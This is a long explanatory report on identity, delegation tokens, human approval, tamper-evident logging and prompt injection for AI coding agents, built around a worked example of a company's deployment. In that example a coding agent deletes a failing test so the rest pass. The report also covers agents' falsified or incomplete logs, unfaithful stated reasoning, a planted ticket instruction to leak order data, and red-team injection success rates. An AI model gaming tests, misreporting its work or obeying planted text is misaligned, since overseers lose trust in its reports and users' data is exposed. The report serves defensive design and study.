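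The draft is also vague about agents. It allows the request to include an actor token but does not define how the login system should check it or whether the resulting grant should name an actor. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft but treat the coding agent differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a separate draft by one of this draft's three authors, proposes a common format for naming actors.

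Parecki and colleagues recommend the grant only for programs that can keep their own credentials secret, which may rule out an agent on Maya's laptop. One example in the draft shows an access token that lasts a day, although NIST and CISA recommend an hour at most. With a token like that, the testing firm would keep accepting the agent until the token expired, even if Maya's company had withdrawn its permission hours earlier.

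Companies are already using the grant, although it is not yet a finished standard. It is the basis of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension for central access control, which reached its stable version in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first login provider to support it, according to MCP's announcement. Anthropic has built it into Claude, and Atlassian, Figma and several other firms accept it on their servers.

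The grant is a specific version of the more general method described in the IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026). That document is the furthest along of the group. The IETF's steering group has approved it, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026). *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an extension that adds agent details to transaction tokens, is still one person's proposal.

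| Draft | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identity chaining across domains | Approved and waiting for publication in June |
| Transaction Tokens | Working group had reached consensus by August; due to go to the steering group in December |
| Identity Assertion grant | Working-group draft, fifth version, in May |
| Transaction Tokens for agents | Individual draft in May |
| Common format for naming actors | Individual draft in April |

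### Signed chains that agents can narrow themselves

In all of these drafts, an agent must get a new token from a server to pass on less authority than it holds. Some researchers would let the agent narrow the token itself. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a framework for authenticated and auditable delegation from people to agents, but a later comparison in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) rates its support for chains of several agents as only partial.

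Prakash designed a token for such chains. Maya, or a system acting for her company, signs the first block, which sets out the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. The coding agent then adds a second block, signed with its own key, that names the deployment agent, states the purpose and passes on only the permission to deploy. It does not have to contact a server first. The live servers check every block, and the check fails if the coding agent tried to pass on more than it received. When the job is done, the deployment agent can add a final block that records the result and the cost.

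Prakash tested the design with agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The design added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.7 seconds, so speed is evidently no obstacle. Each handover made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks across six categories, but this is weaker evidence than the timing result because the system's designer also chose the attacks.

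The test by Donno and colleagues is more informative because two of their attacks succeeded. They simulated an insurance claim that passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own requests, and a separate document recorded what the patient had authorized. The insurer's agent had to check both, since a genuine request from the hospital does not prove that the patient agreed to it.

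Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks, including altered amounts, false senders and repeated requests. The system rejected 14. In the other, the patient's agent had passed permissions to the hospital's agent, and the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements. The check accepted the addition because it verified the order of the agents and the final destination but didn't compare their permissions. The test covered this component in isolation, and an outsider would have needed a secret key to use the same attack against the whole system.

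In a separate experiment, they gave the hospital's agent that key, as the design required. All the agents used the same key to protect the authorization document, and anyone who can check a document with a shared key can also forge one. The hospital's agent raised the authorized amount from 120 to 9,000 euros and recalculated the protective code, and the altered document passed every later check.

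Maya's company could make the same mistake if the coding agent and the deployment agent shared a key. The coding agent could then rewrite what Maya had approved. A private key held only by Maya's login system would prevent this, because the agents could check signatures made with it but not produce them. Prakash's design uses private keys this way.

The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, not counting network time, and the security data came to 3.87 kilobytes. Donno and colleagues also ran five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. But the system's response to a given attack never varies, so the repeats add little to the original result.

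Neither test covers revocation, which is harder for tokens that agents extend without contacting a server. *AgentCap* (2026) handles it by checking the whole chain at every use. The service works back from the last token to the first, checking that each signature and narrowing is valid and that no link has been revoked. If Maya withdrew the coding agent's authority at 9:44, the deployment agent's next request would fail. However, the live servers need up-to-date revocation data for every link, which brings back some of the dependence on a central system that self-narrowing tokens were meant to remove.

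*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that such proposals preserve the delegation chain, narrow authority at each step, tie it to one task and leave evidence for auditors. It cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### When no user is present

The company also runs an agent that searches the code for outdated libraries at 2 a.m. each night. Nobody requests the individual runs, so the intersection rule has no requester's permissions to include, and only the other two sets, the agent's own permissions and the task, limit what it can do. The agent's permissions should therefore be narrower than the coding agent's. For example, it might propose updates for a developer to accept in the morning.

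A company may want to run such an agent under the name of whoever set it up, because the other systems are designed to take requests from a user. With Transaction Tokens, a program that starts a job on a timer can similarly impersonate a user it selects from information it has, or it can use its own identity. It can name the user in an unsigned message, but the token service must still authenticate the program and decide whether to allow the request. If the token service's policy is lax, changes the program makes overnight without Maya's involvement could be recorded under her name.

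When an agent acts for itself, naming it as the subject is more accurate. Jones and colleagues note that a party acting for itself is neither delegating nor impersonating, so no actor field is needed. The proposed extension of transaction tokens for agents also takes this approach.

*SentinelAgent* (2026), which proposes delegation chains for US federal agencies, instead requires every chain to begin with a human user. For the night agent, that user might be Omar, who approved the schedule. This guarantees that a person's name is on every action, though the name can mislead. Omar agreed in May that the agent should look for outdated libraries, but he did not make the decision in August to replace the one that handles payments.

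Fisher and Galluzzo propose binding each agent to a person or a system, which allows for agents without a user, but the company still needs to list a responsible person in its registry. It could reasonably hold Omar responsible for the agent's limits and maintenance, and record separately what triggered each run. Whether he or his employer is legally liable for damage depends on law and contracts, not on whose name is in a token.

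Maya might also start a long job at 6 p.m. and go home. She is absent when the agent acts at midnight, but she asked for the work, so the tokens should still name her as the subject. The agent will need new tokens during the evening. Under the Identity Assertion grant, it may get them with a refresh token, without Maya signing in again. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the login system use current information about her each time. If the company closes her account at 8 p.m., the agent's next request for a grant should fail.

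## Human approval and its limits

Maya's token from 9:15 lets the coding agent work for her even if she has since gone to a meeting. If her company wants a person to agree to the deployment itself, it needs human-in-the-loop approval, in which a person confirms an action before the agent performs it. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a person's to support these approvals.

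The delegated tokens show only that Maya let the agent act for her. To show that she agreed to put a particular build on the live servers, the company needs an approval tied to that action.

### One approval for one deployment

Suppose the authorization server refuses to issue a token for the live servers until Maya approves the deployment. At 9:42, once the deployment agent's own tests have passed, the company's login system shows her this page:

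```
You asked:   "Fix the bug in ticket 4812."
Action:      Deploy build 8c1f to the live storefront
Agents:      Deployment agent, at the request of
             coding agent, copy 7f3a
Effect:      Changes the checkout page for all customers.
             The coding agent deleted one failing test
             before the other tests passed.    [evidence]
To undo:     Restore build 8b90

             [Deny]      [Approve with passkey]
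```

The page follows four principles from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). It repeats the user's request word for word, gives the exact action, describes the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and links its statements to evidence. The facts should come from a trusted record of the agent's actual calls, because an agent summarizing its own work might report only that all tests passed.

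If the agent controls a browser on Maya's laptop, it might click "Approve" itself, so her sign-in at 9:15 doesn't prove that she is the one clicking now. The page therefore asks for a passkey, a private key on a device such as her phone, which she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. According to NIST's August post, the standards body FIDO is also in the early stages of looking at ways to issue authenticators to agents and bind them to users.

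The login system computes a hash of the action, the build, the destination, the agents' names and the expiry time, and Maya's passkey signs it. The authorization server then compares these details with the deployment agent's token request. If the coding agent has made another change since Maya approved, the build no longer matches and she has to approve again.

The approval works once and expires at 9:47. If Maya is away until then, the agent has to ask again. A longer limit would be more convenient, but a build that was safe to deploy at 9:42 could overwrite a colleague's work at noon.

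Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of such a page matters. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a short conventional prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's instructions and a full log as well approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged by the four principles, and approved 24.2%.

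The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment mainly supports showing people more information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 seconds with the arranged facts. Even with the arranged facts, people approved about one bad request in four.

### Approval fatigue

Maya can spare 33 seconds for a deployment, but probably not for every command the agent runs. In NIST's post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn of "consent fatigue" and compare it to MFA bombing, in which an attacker sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often can have the same effect without an attacker, because users learn to click "allow" so the work can continue. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that such approvals undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide.

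Anthropic's published figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, fit this warning. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. When OpenAI had a second AI agent review requests from its coding agent, Codex, the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. A better test of human approval is whether people catch the dangerous requests.

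Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about 83% approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than Maya would, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval.

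Survey evidence suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are little more careful than others when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

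Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is an argument for asking mostly about those.

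### When a tool asks for information

Some requests to the user are for information. Under the Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature, the coding agent might call a deployment tool, which replies that it needs more input, such as which region to update first. The agent program shows Maya a form, which she can submit, decline or dismiss. If she submits it, the program repeats the call with her answer.

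A form can also ask for a password, and Maya's answer would pass through the agent program, which might log it or send it to the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from using forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. A server that needs such a secret must send the user to a web page instead. The agent program must show the user the full address and get their consent, then open the page in a way that prevents both the program and the model from reading what the user types.

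The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the one whose task led to the request. Otherwise an attacker could start a request, trick Maya into opening the link, and have the server attach her access to the attacker's account.

These rules only work if the server follows them. A malicious server can label a field "deployment code" to try to get Maya to enter her password. The agent program must show which server sent the request and let her decline, but the specification doesn't require the program to detect a disguised request. The model could also ask for the password in ordinary conversation, where the elicitation rules don't apply.

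A form is also a poor way to approve a deployment, because a compromised agent program could submit a "yes" that Maya never gave. It would be safer for the server to send her to the company's own approval page, where she has to use her passkey.

### Asking less often

Fisher and Galluzzo mention approving a "flight plan" for an agent's actions in advance as a way to reduce fatigue. People seem to read plans, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design rather than a safety concern.

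If Maya approves a plan at 9:16 to find the fault, fix the checkout page, run the tests and deploy, she agrees to deploy a build that doesn't exist yet, and she won't learn about the deleted test. The company also needs software that blocks any step outside the plan. Checkpoints along the way would help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

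The company could instead require human approval only for high-impact actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But nobody would then review the routine steps, which can together cause serious harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then sends to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a rule applied only to the final step would allow the report to be sent.

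Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. One group decided on every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

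The people with rules received about 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet they stopped only 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an excess action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan didn't assign all the participants at random, and some of the excess actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance, may have seemed helpful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who receive fewer requests will review each one more carefully.

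Automatic checks replace the human reviewer with an AI model. Claude Code's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. According to Anthropic, the checker usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing with a miss rate as high as 81%. In that testing, more than a third of the actions fell outside the checker's scope.

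OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats in Cursor, another coding tool, lead to an interruption, partly because the agent can often find a safer route after a refusal.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap doesn't expand the agent's permissions, but if the checker makes a mistake, no person has had a chance to stop the action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Maya's deployment is one of those. Her company could sensibly check routine commands automatically and keep the full approval page for deployments.

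People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% by their 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's summary of Anthropic's research. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting works for a file edit that Maya can reverse, but she may be too late to stop a deployment that takes seconds.

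### Whether a careless click makes Maya responsible

If the new build breaks the checkout page, the signed approval shows that Maya agreed to it, even if she didn't understand it. Wu and colleagues think developers are responsible for both the code their agents write and the actions the agents take. This view has some merit, because Maya chose to use the agent and could have refused the request.

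*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) puts more of the blame on the tools. It examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly concludes that prompts without context leave users "essentially guessing".

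How much Maya is to blame probably depends on what she could reasonably have known. If the page showed the deleted test and she approved the request in two seconds, she deserves some of the blame. If it showed only a build number and was the sixtieth request that morning, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process. Turning on automatic approval is a more deliberate choice, but people often do it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. An employer that offers only those two options shares responsibility for the result.

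Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to AWS's idea of giving an agent more freedom as its record improves. If Maya approved the last fifty deployments without reading the page, those approvals are little evidence of whether the agent can be trusted with the next one.

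## Records that tie actions to agents and people

If build 8c1f breaks the checkout page, Maya's share of the blame depends on what the approval page showed her and what the agents did before and after she approved. The company can find this out only if it kept good records. Booth and colleagues want logs that link each action to the agent that took it. They ask how to trace the action back to a person's authorization, and how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner".

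### The log entry for Maya's deployment

At 9:43 the deployment agent puts the fix on the live servers. A gateway that every deployment must pass through might write this entry:

```
{
  "time":     "2026-05-11T09:43:20Z",
  "agent":    "spiffe://shop.example/deployment-agent",
  "caller":   "coding-agent",
  "person":   "maya",
  "task":     "ticket 4812",
  "token_id": "e07d52",
  "tool":     "deploy",
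  "inputs":   { "build": "8c1f", "target": "live storefront" },
  "result":   "succeeded; replaced build 8b90",
  "approval": { "id": "ap-771", "by": "maya",
                "time": "2026-05-11T09:42:50Z" }
}
```

The gateway takes the agent, the caller and the person from the chain of actors in the deployment agent's token. Each field helps an investigator answer a different question, and some of the answers disappear if the agent uses Maya's own account:

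| Field | Question it helps answer | If the agent used Maya's account |
|---|---|---|
| `time` | When did this happen, and what came before it? | Same |
| `agent` | Which program deployed the build? | Shows only Maya |
| `caller` | Which program asked for the deployment? | Missing |
| `person` | Whom was the agent acting for? | Shows Maya, even if she was doing the work herself |
| `task` | What was the work for? | Probably missing |
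| `token_id` | Which grant of access did the agent use, and for what else? | Shows a login session that also covers Maya's own work |
| `tool` | What kind of action was it? | Same |
| `inputs` | Which build went where? | Same |
| `result` | Did it work, and what did it replace? | Same |
| `approval` | Who agreed to this build, and when? | Same with a passkey; otherwise the agent could have clicked |

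With a shared account, the company would still have a fairly good record of what happened but a poor one of who did it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), an IETF draft that the WIMSE working group has since adopted, proposes a minimum set of fields for records of agents' actions. The fields cover the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the action, the access decision, the time, and an identifier that links related entries. They also cover any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause. The draft recommends logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

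Their minimum requires the requested action but not the inputs that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email, as Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Maya's company could therefore meet the minimum with an entry that shows the agent deployed something but omits the build number.

It also matters which system recorded the approval. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's name, but the authorization server had no matching grant. The confirmation shows only that a person or program clicked in a window that the agent's own software controls. The entry for Maya's deployment instead refers to an approval that the company's login system recorded.

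### Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints

Anyone who controls the disk can overwrite a log file, so no log is tamper-proof. But a company can make a log tamper-evident, meaning a check will reveal later changes.

Each system sends its log entries to a central service, which signs each one with a private key. If someone without the key changes an entry, its signature no longer matches. But signing entries separately doesn't show whether someone has deleted one, since the remaining signatures are still valid.

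To solve this, the log service chains the entries together. It computes a hash for each entry that also covers the previous entry's hash, and then signs the result:

```
H(i) = SHA-256( H(i-1) || i || entry(i) )
S(i) = Sign( log service's private key, H(i) )
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, `i` is the entry's number, and `||` joins the parts end to end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from outside the machine they run on, uses this formula. It also specifies exactly how to write out each entry, because even an extra space would change the hash.

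Finally, the company regularly sends the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to a place where its own staff can't change it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that locks files against changes, or a transparency log, a public list that only allows additions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain but notes that timestamping services and other logs can do a similar job if the company is clear about whom it has to trust. The entries can stay inside the company, since the checkpoint is only a short string of characters.

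Suppose the log contains three entries. Real hashes have 64 characters, so these are invented short ones:

```
H(0) = 0000
H(1) = hash of H(0), 1, "09:31 coding-agent commits fix"        = 4be1
H(2) = hash of H(1), 2, "09:40 coding-agent deletes test"       = 90c7
H(3) = hash of H(2), 3, "09:43 deployment-agent deploys 8c1f"   = d25a

Checkpoint sent outside the company at 09:45: entry 3, d25a
```

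That afternoon, an administrator who wants to hide the deleted test changes "deletes test" to "runs test" in entry 2. What an auditor finds depends on how much else the administrator rewrites:

| What the administrator rewrites | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | Entry 2 now hashes to 1f38, but the log lists 90c7 |
| Entry 2 and its hash | Entry 3 now hashes to 77b0, but the log lists d25a |
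| Entry 2 and both hashes | The log is consistent but ends in 77b0, while the checkpoint is d25a |

The administrator would also have to sign the new hashes. Most employees couldn't do that, but someone who controls the log service could, and then only the outside checkpoint would expose the change. Checkpoints therefore have to be frequent. If the company sent one only at midnight, the administrator could rewrite that day's earlier entries in the afternoon and no check would reveal it.

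### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects an entry only after the log service has received it. If the coding agent deletes a test but reports running it, the log service will sign and chain the false report like any other. An unreported action also leaves no gap in the numbering.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a coding agent that kept a hash chain over its own record. They made the agent program falsify the record while writing it. In 14 runs the program left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

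Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the agent program rejects them and records neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked calls the model had made, for this or a similar reason, though each record looked complete.

The remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the agent program and the model, as well as every process the agent started and every file it changed. Comparing this log with the agent's own record in both directions exposed all 28 falsified records. In a harder test, with comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so longer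 jobs may be harder to check.

It was important to monitor both the model and the machine. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model, so the record of the model's traffic contained the false result. The record of processes still showed that the test program had failed. For Maya's ticket, the record of file changes would be the useful one, because the remaining tests really do pass after the coding agent deletes the failing test.

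None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A company that wants such a record has to add it, for instance by having its gateway and code repository keep their own logs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log can never establish that every action followed a policy, because the log would look the same if the agent had also taken a forbidden action and left it out. A company therefore needs more than that log to show compliance. Disproving such a claim is easier. One deployment with no recorded approval refutes the claim that Maya's company approves every deployment, as long as the record of approvals is complete.

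When an agent and a person share an account, even a second record may not show which of them acted. In another of their constructed cases, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The gateway's record alone can't show whether the agent sent the fourth without logging it or a person used the same account.

### What non-repudiation requires

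Booth and colleagues also want non-repudiation, which requires evidence that must convince an outsider, such as a court, who has no reason to trust the company's own log.

The party must sign with a private key that nobody else can use, so a secret shared by two agents isn't enough. The signature must also cover the exact action, which the protections described so far don't ensure. Mutual TLS proves the deployment agent's identity to the gateway while they are connected, but it leaves no signature on the request that an outsider could check later. A DPoP proof is signed, but it doesn't cover the request's content.

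The deployment agent would therefore have to sign the request itself, or another system would have to produce signed evidence of it. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a pair of records for this purpose. The first is made before the agent sends the request and commits to the exact request that the system authorized. The second commits to the request that the system recorded as sent. If the agent received permission to deploy build 8c1f but sent a request to deploy 8c20, the two records would not match. The proposal is an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted.

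The agent's certificate lasts an hour, but a dispute may begin months later. An investigator in August needs the old certificate, the issuer's public key from May, and proof that the agent signed the request while the certificate was valid. Without that proof, the company could argue that someone stole the agent's private key later and backdated the request. A checkpoint helps because any entry it covers must have existed when the company published the checkpoint.

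Even with all this in place, a signature by the agent's key proves only that someone or something used the key. As with DPoP, an attacker who has taken over the agent could have done this. The signature also isn't evidence that Maya wanted the deployment.

Her passkey signature on the approval is better evidence, because it shows that someone unlocked her device and approved this particular build, though not that she read the page. Approvals by voice or video are weaker. Khoury and Cerda (2026), in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, warn that synthetic media can convincingly imitate a person in a phone call or virtual meeting. They want each approval record to include how the system authenticated the person and the evidence that the person was real. The log entry above records only who approved the deployment and when, so the login system would have to store these details under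 the approval's number.

### Logging intent

"Intent" could refer to what Maya wanted or to why the agent acted. The company can log Maya's request word for word, which is reasonable evidence of what she wanted. For the agent's reasons, the company can log only the text the model produced, such as a plan or an explanation.

Suppose the coding agent writes "This test is obsolete" just before it deletes the failing test. A signed log can prove that the model produced that sentence at 9:40, but not that this was why the agent deleted the test. Research gives several reasons to doubt that it was.

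Some experiments add a hint to a question and check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models that relied on the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), but those models are now old. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found more encouraging results. Models' explanations generally helped others predict what the models would do in similar cases, though about 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% from two small ones, misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It chose to do nothing and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to act.

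*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had agents play poker and examined their reasoning separately from their decisions. The agents almost always carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. If the same is true of coding agents, an agent's logged decision is a good guide to what it did next, but its logged reasoning is much less reliable as an explanation of why.

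In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

An agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping, because an explanation that doesn't match the action is grounds to investigate. But the log should label them as the model's output and keep them separate from the actions that other systems recorded. An investigator who treats them as the agent's actual motive may clear the agent just because its explanation sounds plausible.

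### Volume, private data and other companies' logs

Log entries take up little space. If forty agents make 5,000 requests each and an entry is about a kilobyte, the log grows by 200 megabytes. Recording everything that passes between an agent and its model takes more space. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the second record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the version they stored was 2.78 times the size.

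Reading the logs is harder than storing them. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37% of the changes. One AI model caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Companies will probably have to rely on automatic comparisons and have people review only the mismatches.

Detailed logs also collect private data. If the coding agent reads `failed-orders.csv` and the log stores everything it read, the customers' names are now in the log, possibly for years. The log is also a minute-by-minute record of Maya's work. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who can see it and how long the company keeps it.

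Any change to the data in a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* chains a hash of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. The company can then erase the customer names, and the chain still passes its check. With a plain hash, though, someone who suspects that an entry contained a particular email address can hash that address and see whether it matches.

Some companies will have to keep logs by law. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. This requirement applies from December 2, 2027 for certain listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A shop's coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. As Zhao and colleagues note, the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to show that a person approved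 every deployment.

When the coding agent uses the outside firm that tests websites, part of the evidence is in that firm's logs, which use different field names and may have timestamps that are a few seconds off. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each participant write its own records and pass along shared context so an investigator can match them. It also proposes using transparency logs to make it hard for a participant to deny later that a record existed. The proposal can't make a firm hand over its logs, so Maya's company would need to secure the right to see them in its contract.

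Records held by other companies can also be an advantage, because Maya's company can't alter them. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 calls from their tests, and all matched the researchers' own second record exactly.

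## Prompt injection and tracking where data came from

Suppose Maya's company lets customers file bug reports, and the person who wrote ticket 4812 included a line to tell any AI system reading it to post the list of failed orders as a public comment. Maya may skim past the line, but the coding agent reads the whole ticket. If the model treats the line as an instruction, the agent opens the list and posts it under its own name, with a valid certificate and valid tokens.

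No identity check fails in this case, which is probably why Booth and colleagues included prompt injection in a paper about identity. They ask what controls help prevent it and what can limit the damage after it happens. The first question covers both direct injection, in which an attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect injection, in which the text is hidden in something the agent reads, such as Maya's ticket.

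Prompt injection works because Maya's request and the ticket reach the model as one continuous stream of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which words carry her authority. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. This works because SQL has a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

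### The confused deputy

If the planted line works, the coding agent becomes a confused deputy, like a deployment agent that deploys for anyone who can send it a message. In Norm Hardy's example from 1988, a compiler had permission to write to the system folder where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held a billing file. A user without access to that file told the compiler to put its debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

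The compiler had permission to write the file, and the system never checked whether the user did, so no break-in was needed. Similarly, the agent can read the failed orders but the ticket's author can't. Delegation doesn't solve this. Even if the company limits the agent to what Maya's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task all allow, that limit doesn't account for the permissions of the ticket's author, who is now directing the work through the ticket.

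### How often injection succeeds

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

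*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and larger test, a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

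| Group | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant | 8.5% |
| Coding agents | 2.51% |
| Agents that operate a computer screen | 3.13% |
| Agents that use other tools | 4.82% |

The competition favored attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But each attack had only one turn to succeed, and the models date from 2025. The rates are therefore only a rough guide to the risk for an agent running on a model from late 2026. Changing models may reduce the risk less than the table suggests, since the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

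A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can file a hundred tickets. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%, so the model evidently resists some attacks however often they are repeated.

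Developers try to prevent injection by training models to ignore planted instructions and by filtering suspicious text. These measures make injections succeed less often, but Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of 12 published defenses in which attackers who adapted to each defense beat most of them more than 90% of the time. A company should therefore expect some injections to succeed.

### How far identity controls limit the damage

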